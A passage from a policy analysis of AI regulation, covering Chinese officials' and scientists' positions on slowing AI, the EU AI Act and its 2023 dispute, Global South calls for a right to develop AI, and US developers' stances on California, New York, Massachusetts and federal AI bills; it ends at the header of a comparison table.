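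Ma Jihua, another telecoms commentator, gave a version of prediction 2 in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. He said companies struggling to keep their lead "want everyone else to slow down", and he expected none of them to slow down themselves. (By the end of November, Amodei and Altman were both saying their companies had.) China's refusal also fits the prediction, since a trailing state that agreed would give up its chance to catch up. The refusal is little evidence for or against prediction 3, because nobody has offered China a cap at the American frontier together with the chips to reach it. But China didn't ask for a cap in either its 2023 initiative or its 2025 action plan, which is some evidence against the idea that trailing states want one.

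### The security minister's six risks

Chinese officials see risks in AI. The day before Guo's first statement, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six of them. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) summarises the essay. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted the contrast between Chen's warnings and the foreign ministry's position.

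The first risk Chen listed was to political security. He wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply in a country with more than 500 million users of AI products. The second was hacking. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new stage, in which some countries and organisations can already find software flaws in bulk and automatically link them into attacks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. The other risks he listed were espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, disruption of society and changes in warfare.

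Amodei and Chen both treat Mythos as proof that AI has become dangerous, but Chen sees it as a foreign capability that someone might use against China. Under the heading of monopoly, Chen accused unnamed countries of using national security as an excuse for blacklists, technology controls and closed-source ecosystems. He thus counted America's restraints on China among the dangers of AI. Loss of control over AI itself is not one of his six headings, though he did worry about opaque algorithms and laws falling behind the technology.

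Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, and he wanted it quickly (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Better defences and tighter domestic rules would reduce most of the risks he listed. A mutual slowdown would help with some, such as hacking, but it would leave China behind the countries he accuses of monopoly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the weaker state joins a mutual pause only if it fears losing control much more than it values winning. Chen's list does not suggest that he weighs the two that way.

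### "Development is paramount"

Senior Chinese researchers discussed the slowdown in more detail at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei's second pacing essay and a statement by Altman appeared. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He argued that China should not hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

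As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives. This exception could turn out to be large, because an AI system that builds its own successor might do both. Amodei's waiting period is aimed at the same process. Panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, a restriction that applies only to systems known to be dangerous could take effect too late, and regulators would need tests or a waiting period for systems that had not yet shown dangerous behavior.

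Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than a few powerful executives with vested interests. Kanchwala reports that he also wanted mandatory incident reporting and cited civil aviation as an industry in which strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Amodei had used the same comparison in June to argue for a power to block releases. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, regardless of demand, so the analogy supports stricter rules than Gong asked for.

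The panellists were advisers and academics, and none announced government policy. They did favour working with the United States on safety, including through the two governments' new channel for reporting AI incidents.

### What developers and scientists have signed

Of the main Chinese developers, Z.ai made the strictest promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the company, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in pledging to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within set limits. It missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing the framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a national industry alliance's commitments on safety testing, data security and transparency. Both sets of commitments are voluntary.

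Alibaba both follows guidance and helps write it. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guideline on using AI safely, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters, along with state institutes and two state-owned banks. Stigler would have expected large companies to seek such influence, though a voluntary guideline gives them little power to keep out competitors.

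Alibaba also has the most ambitious stated goal. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence that ends with systems improving themselves. In June 2026 an executive at its cloud business said China was only "100 days behind" the United States at the frontier (Shen, 2026), a smaller gap than the four to nine months in outside estimates. A company that thinks it is this close has little reason to want development to stop.

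DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, because it could eventually take over most jobs. He wanted AI companies to warn the public about this. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has emphasised efficiency, and Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*, a summary of a Davos panel, records a claim that Chinese companies match frontier developers' performance with 1% of the resources. If that were even roughly true, chip controls would do little to hold China back.

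The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of its own. Several people at the Shanghai conference it covers argued that American limits on compute can make Chinese AI less safe. This is plausible because safety tests and research need chips, but a developer short of chips still decides how many to use for safety.

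Some of China's best-known scientists want much more restraint than its companies or government do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. That October, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and halt it if the models showed worrying abilities.

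Yao, Xue and Zhang went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Of these scientists, Xue has had the most direct role in policy. He chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance when it published national principles for responsible AI in 2019.

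## Europe and the Global South: two answers from governments that trail

China trails the United States by months, but most other governments are much further behind. Neither Mistral, Europe's best developer, nor any developer in Africa or Latin America is close to the frontier. These governments cannot slow the leaders by restraining their own companies. The European Union instead passed a law that foreign developers must obey to sell to its 450 million people. Governments in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have mostly asked for a share of the technology and a guarantee that nobody will withhold it.

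### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its *General FAQ* says the basic duties of developers are to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who publish their model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

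The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, so these duties could apply to an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. This right matters most to trailing developers, since a model can now cross the threshold and still be far from the frontier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

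*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. These duties cover open-weight models too. But someone who retrains a published model becomes responsible for it only if the retraining takes more than a third of the original compute, and removing safeguards usually takes far less.

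The developer has to notify the Commission but doesn't need a licence or have to wait for permission. For general-purpose models, the Act therefore doesn't require the "European-style" prior approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small companies face a higher ceiling relative to their turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a small developer would probably pay much less than the maximum.

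Enforcement may be weak at first. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

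The Act also regulates models as products. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. The Commission counts some internal use as putting a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. But much of the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei could happen in California before the Act applied. The Act sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast developers may improve it. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the law responded to the letter calling for a pause. They shared its concern about the speed of progress but asked for a global summit instead.

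### The dispute of November 2023

Negotiators nearly dropped the rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament's June 2023 version covered all of these models, then called foundation models, whatever their size. By autumn the negotiators were discussing a lighter approach, with the heaviest duties only for the most powerful models.

At a meeting in Brussels on 9 November, national officials objected to any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal mainly to Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that heavy regulation would leave them behind American and Chinese competitors.

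Mistral was seven months old, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised it and held shares in it. In June 2023 he had helped organise a letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued for binding safety rules on products that use AI, but not on the models inside them. Governments ban malware, he pointed out, but they don't regulate the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it.

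The comparison is weaker for a model that can write the malware itself, because the model can supply the skill an inexperienced attacker lacks. A programming language gives that attacker very little help.

France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a joint paper, which Euractiv (2023) reported on 19 November. They opposed statutory rules for foundation models because they considered the legal norms untested, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)). Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would draw up guidelines. Companies could choose whether to sign the commitments, which would bind those that did, but there would be no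 sanctions at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*).

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November.

The three governments also rejected an earlier proposal to make the code binding only on the largest developers, most of them American. They wanted it to cover small developers too, because they thought customers would otherwise trust European models less. If trailing states mainly wanted to burden the leaders, these three should have welcomed the exemption for small developers. But the code carried no sanctions, so extending it to small developers would have burdened them little.

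Mistral's own opposition is easier to explain by self-interest. The company had little revenue to spend on compliance and was about to release Mistral Large, which narrowly exceeded the threshold that legislators eventually chose. Prediction 4 is that a company in that position will resist most strongly.

On 9 December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added the class of models with systemic risk. The code remained only as one way for developers to show compliance with the law. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced, and said it was already far behind the Americans and Chinese. France nevertheless accepted the text in February 2024, as did Germany and Italy.

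Mistral continued its campaign in July 2025, when Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main obligations, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code of practice the same month.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU later delayed part of the Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that has its own safety rules, such as a medical device.

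The law firm CMS explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up regulators. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes a separate exemption for AI in machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended law, which still includes a class for models with systemic risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the changes.

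In 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate the uses of AI and leave models to a voluntary code. By August 2026 the EU was enforcing its rules on models, while most of the rules on high-risk uses were still more than a year away. This suited European industry, because European banks, employers and manufacturers would have borne much of the cost of the high-risk rules, while most models trained with more than 10^25 operations were foreign. But the technical standards for the high-risk rules were also late, which was a real obstacle to applying them, and the Commission faced no similar obstacle in enforcing the rules on models.

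### The right to develop

Governments in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often describe AI policy as a matter of fairness between countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China proposed it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it (Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024)).

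The assembly declared that states should enjoy "equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment, decommissioning and use" of AI. It noted that developing countries were struggling to keep pace, and asked richer ones for training, finance and technology on mutually agreed terms. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China can use against American export controls. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that most people in developing countries had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it (China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024)).

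A year later the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, made a stronger claim. Their statement on AI governance declared that all countries, at any stage of economic development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They wanted help with access to "critical components", which would include chips, and they defended each country's right to make its own AI rules. They also warned against technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market, extending to countries Stigler's complaint that regulation keeps out new competitors.

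Brazil hosted the BRICS summit, and its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). Trivium China noted that the BRICS statement on AI governance resembles Xi's 2023 initiative (*BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative*, 2025).

The 55-member African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The "Africa-centric" strategy concentrates on building data centres, skills, local datasets and companies. In it, the Union also asks governments to manage risks such as bias, disinformation, job losses and damage to African cultures. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI development on the continent.

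The UN resolution and the BRICS statement do not mention licences for frontier models, compute thresholds or a pause, and the African strategy does not propose any of them. The resolution and the BRICS statement also exclude military AI. BRICS leaders came closest to discussing such limits in a passage on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They wanted developers to research it ethically and use it to speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They feared that a few actors would control it and make everyone else dependent on them.

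These governments have neither endorsed nor opposed licensing, and they might accept a licence that exempted their own developers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost every developer in Africa, India and Brazil. A pause would be harder to reconcile with the BRICS statement, because it could leave the most advanced AI with the few companies that already have it. A cap on the most advanced AI would fit the statement better, but none of these texts includes a proposal for one.

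BRICS leaders were meeting in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown. Their declaration described AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026).

### The fear of technology denial

India has long experience of foreign limits on technology. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States, Canada and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to sell listed materials and equipment only under strict conditions. The group largely shut India out of nuclear trade until 2008, when it granted India a waiver.

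India had also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it considers discriminatory. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a bomb before 1967. This is a freeze like the one in the earlier worked example, because those five kept their weapons and the other signatories promised not to build any.

A closer precedent for AI is the United States' refusal in the 1980s to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted. It approved only a weaker one, for weather forecasting. India set up a state research centre to build its own machines and unveiled the first, PARAM 8000, in 1991. An Indian official who remembers this may see a treaty that limits computing power as the same policy with a new justification.

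Recent American rules have given these countries more reasons to worry. Biden's January 2025 chip rule, which Trump's officials never enforced, would have capped how much computing power most countries could import. It exempted ten EU members but not India or Brazil. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off foreign customers without warning. The November 2026 rule targets Chinese customers, but companies in Brazil and Indonesia, both members of BRICS, will also face delays while their suppliers seek licences.

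The nuclear example also gives some reason to think trailing countries can accept unequal rules. Nearly every developing country joined the NPT, including Brazil in 1998. They agreed to give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and in return the treaty recognized their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy. The IAEA also helps countries use the technology. In 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an AI agency modeled mainly on the inspections. Altman's July 2026 plan, which offers access in return for compliance, is closer to the NPT's bargain.

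That bargain would be harder to make for AI. Power stations use much less enriched uranium than bombs usually do, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. But the same AI model may be able to design both a vaccine and a biological weapon. A government that accepted access through an American company's servers would also depend on that company and on Washington.

### India and Brazil at home

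India briefly asked for something close to a licence for some AI models. In April 2023 its IT ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. But on 1 March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered officials, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users. A minister soon said that the advisory did not apply to start-ups, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

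The advisory had doubtful legal force and, much like China's registration rules, was a reaction to political content. It still shows that a trailing government can want control over releases when a foreign model embarrasses it. India retreated quickly after technology companies and start-ups objected, which suggests it had little desire to discourage AI investment.

India's government said in guidelines published in November 2025 that existing laws could deal with most of AI's risks and that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. The following month, a member of parliament introduced a bill that would create an ethics committee and impose fines for misuse, but bills from individual members almost never become law in India.

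India took the same approach when it hosted the AI summit of February 2026. The summit's declaration promoted wider access to AI, respect for national sovereignty and a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading the technology (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*).

Brazil is trying to combine the right to develop with a binding law. Its main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. Like the European law, it bans some uses and imposes duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. But it defines those risks by their effects on people's rights and sets no compute threshold. It does not require a licence to train a model or impose a pause.

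The bill would also make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted work, as Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Since the largest developers are foreign, American companies would pay much of the money that goes to Brazilian publishers and artists. A country with no frontier developer loses little by demanding these payments, unless the companies respond by withholding their products.

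The lower house has been slower than the Senate. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with senators (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026), and the bill was still in the lower house in November. Meanwhile, a committee approved a narrower bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

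### Divisions within the group

These governments agree on the right to develop partly because that principle leaves open who should provide the technology. In September 2025, BRICS foreign ministers said they wanted AI governance under the United Nations (SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025)). Yet China has promoted its own AI organisation in Shanghai, and India has used its summit to present itself as a leader of the developing world. In 2026, BRICS ministers congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged the conference in Shanghai, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

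China's interests also differ from those of the countries it speaks for. It has developers close to the frontier and mainly needs chips, while most African governments first need electricity, data centres and money. In a joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies (2026) complained that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms. By most measures, China is one of those countries. Poorer countries that use Chinese open-weight models also rely on China for the next version.

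The United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS in 2024, reached a preliminary agreement with the United States in May 2025 to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best processors. It therefore has less reason to fight American export controls than governments without such a deal.

The group can also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2026, divisions over the war in Iran kept BRICS foreign ministers from issuing a joint statement (*Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026)). China and India do not always agree even on technology denial. China complains about chip controls, but it has opposed India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016 on the grounds that India has not signed the NPT.

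## Does a developer's rank predict its stance? The record on actual bills and codes

A company can call for regulation in a speech and still oppose every law that legislators write, so its position on a particular bill or code is better evidence of what it will accept. From 2024 to 2026, the largest American developers had about a dozen chances to take such a position. The fullest record is for SB 1047, the California bill that Musk endorsed and OpenAI opposed.

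### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) in February 2024. The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A retrained copy of such a model counted as a new one if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model had yet crossed the 10^26 threshold. Training Meta's largest, Llama 3.1-405B, took 38% of that number of operations.

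Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it and could use it in-house only for training and evaluation.

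Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop the violation.

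Under the bill, each developer would have judged for itself whether a risk was unreasonable and faced a lawsuit if it judged badly, so no developer would have needed a licence. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made this point in the bill's favour in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

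### How Anthropic's objections changed the bill

Earlier versions were stricter. They would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury, and let the state seek large penalties before anyone had been harmed.

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly on 23 July that it did not support the bill in that form. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product. It wanted developers to write whatever protocol they thought best, and to share liability if a bad protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It wanted the state to be able to act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also wanted to abolish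 the new division and extend the deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days.

These changes would have left officials with little power over a company that published a weak protocol and followed it. The threat of liability might still have deterred such a company, but a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the US Senate to require safety tests before release.

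Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests in mid-August. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Brookings judged that this change probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, because courts have applied that standard for centuries.

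Other changes made the bill stricter. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and extended the ban on commercial and public use of dangerous models to cover internal use. They kept the 72-hour deadline.

In a letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the one it had wanted. Amodei, who signed the letter, leaned in favour of the bill without endorsing it. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. He expected companies like Anthropic to manage the burden and smaller ones to be largely exempt.

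### Who opposed the bill, and why Newsom vetoed it

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. It argued that only the federal government had the expertise to handle threats such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the rules. But the federal alternatives it praised, such as a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, would not have imposed comparable duties. Congress could also have overridden SB 1047 at any time with a stricter or milder law.

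Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). Meta had complained in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Meta had a stronger case than OpenAI or Google because the duty of reasonable care extended to versions of a model that others made by retraining it, although the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million retraining Llama would have had no obligations under the bill, while Meta would have had to guard against what that person might do.

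Many smaller organisations objected too, although the bill exempted them. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator, warning that vague language could "kill California tech". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a coalition of trade groups asked Newsom to veto the bill.

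Musk was the only head of a large developer to endorse the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that xAI's head of legal joined employees of several leading AI companies in signing a letter of support.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

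Newsom explicitly rejected the argument that California should not regulate threats to national security. He thought the state might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing. His reasoning therefore gave little support to OpenAI and even less to start-ups, because he criticised the threshold that exempted them.

### Rules on disclosure in 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked Congress that year to override state AI laws, though not necessarily for ten years with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Legislators later tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three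 Years* (2026).

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models that same month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

A company could sign the code and still dislike the rules. The Act's duties applied to Meta anyway, and the code was the simplest way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied to weaken the Act's treatment of general-purpose models. In 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI told EU officials that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses.

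In California, Wiener followed SB 1047 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the earlier bill's audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested a year earlier.

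Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, a few days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom, urging him to align California's rules with federal and international ones instead of adding more. Some observers took this as opposition, but the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. A trade group that represents Google opposed the bill, arguing that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

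New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed the act through three groups, including the AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded. A group with ties to Google also opposed it.

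### Audits, evaluators and the federal bills of 2026

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits as well as disclosure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. OpenAI had endorsed the approach in May.

That month's endorsement did not extend to the stricter plan that the Massachusetts Senate passed on 24 July. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines, whereas independent evaluators in Massachusetts would also judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured 50 people or did $1 billion of damage. They would do this at least every 120 days and publish their findings, but the state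 could not use them to halt development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI warned that the bill's reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and wanted other states to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The evaluations would cost more, but they could find problems that a more limited check would miss. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic.

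The plan would cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million and cap fines at $3 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026). That cap is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, so OpenAI and Google probably had more to fear from the published findings than from the fine.

The plan may never become law. The Senate put it in an economic development bill, but the House passed its own version without any rules on AI. In early December negotiators were still trying to reconcile the two, and they have until 5 January 2027 to do so, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

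Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo outside audits twice a year. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still have regulated how people use those models. Tech Times reported that unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Industry groups opposed it too (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

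By December there were three stricter proposals, which the news site Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under all three, the Commerce Department would house a new regulator, models would undergo evaluations, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to follow.
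- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act resembles what Altman asked for in 2023, and the SAFE AI Act would give legal force to much of what Amodei asked for in September and November. Their companies' positions on these bills would therefore be unusually informative, but neither company's was clear by early December.

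### Counting the positions

The table records what each company said about each text. L means the company was leading at the time, and T means it was trailing, judged by Epoch AI's capability scores. Meta counts as leading in 2024 because Llama 3.1 was within a point of the best model that July, and xAI does when it signed the EU code because of Grok 4. "Unknown" means the company's own position is unclear, even if a trade group took a position.

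The last two columns count how often each prediction was right. Prediction 1 is that leaders favour rules with fixed costs and smaller rivals oppose them, so a leader in favour or a trailing developer against counts as a hit. Prediction 4 is that developers above a threshold resist it. Every company with a clear position was above the relevant threshold or likely to cross it, so each opponent counts as a hit. Massachusetts bases its threshold on revenue instead of compute, but the same logic applies. Signing the EU code counts as support, even for xAI, which signed only part of it.

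| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Prediction 1 | Prediction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
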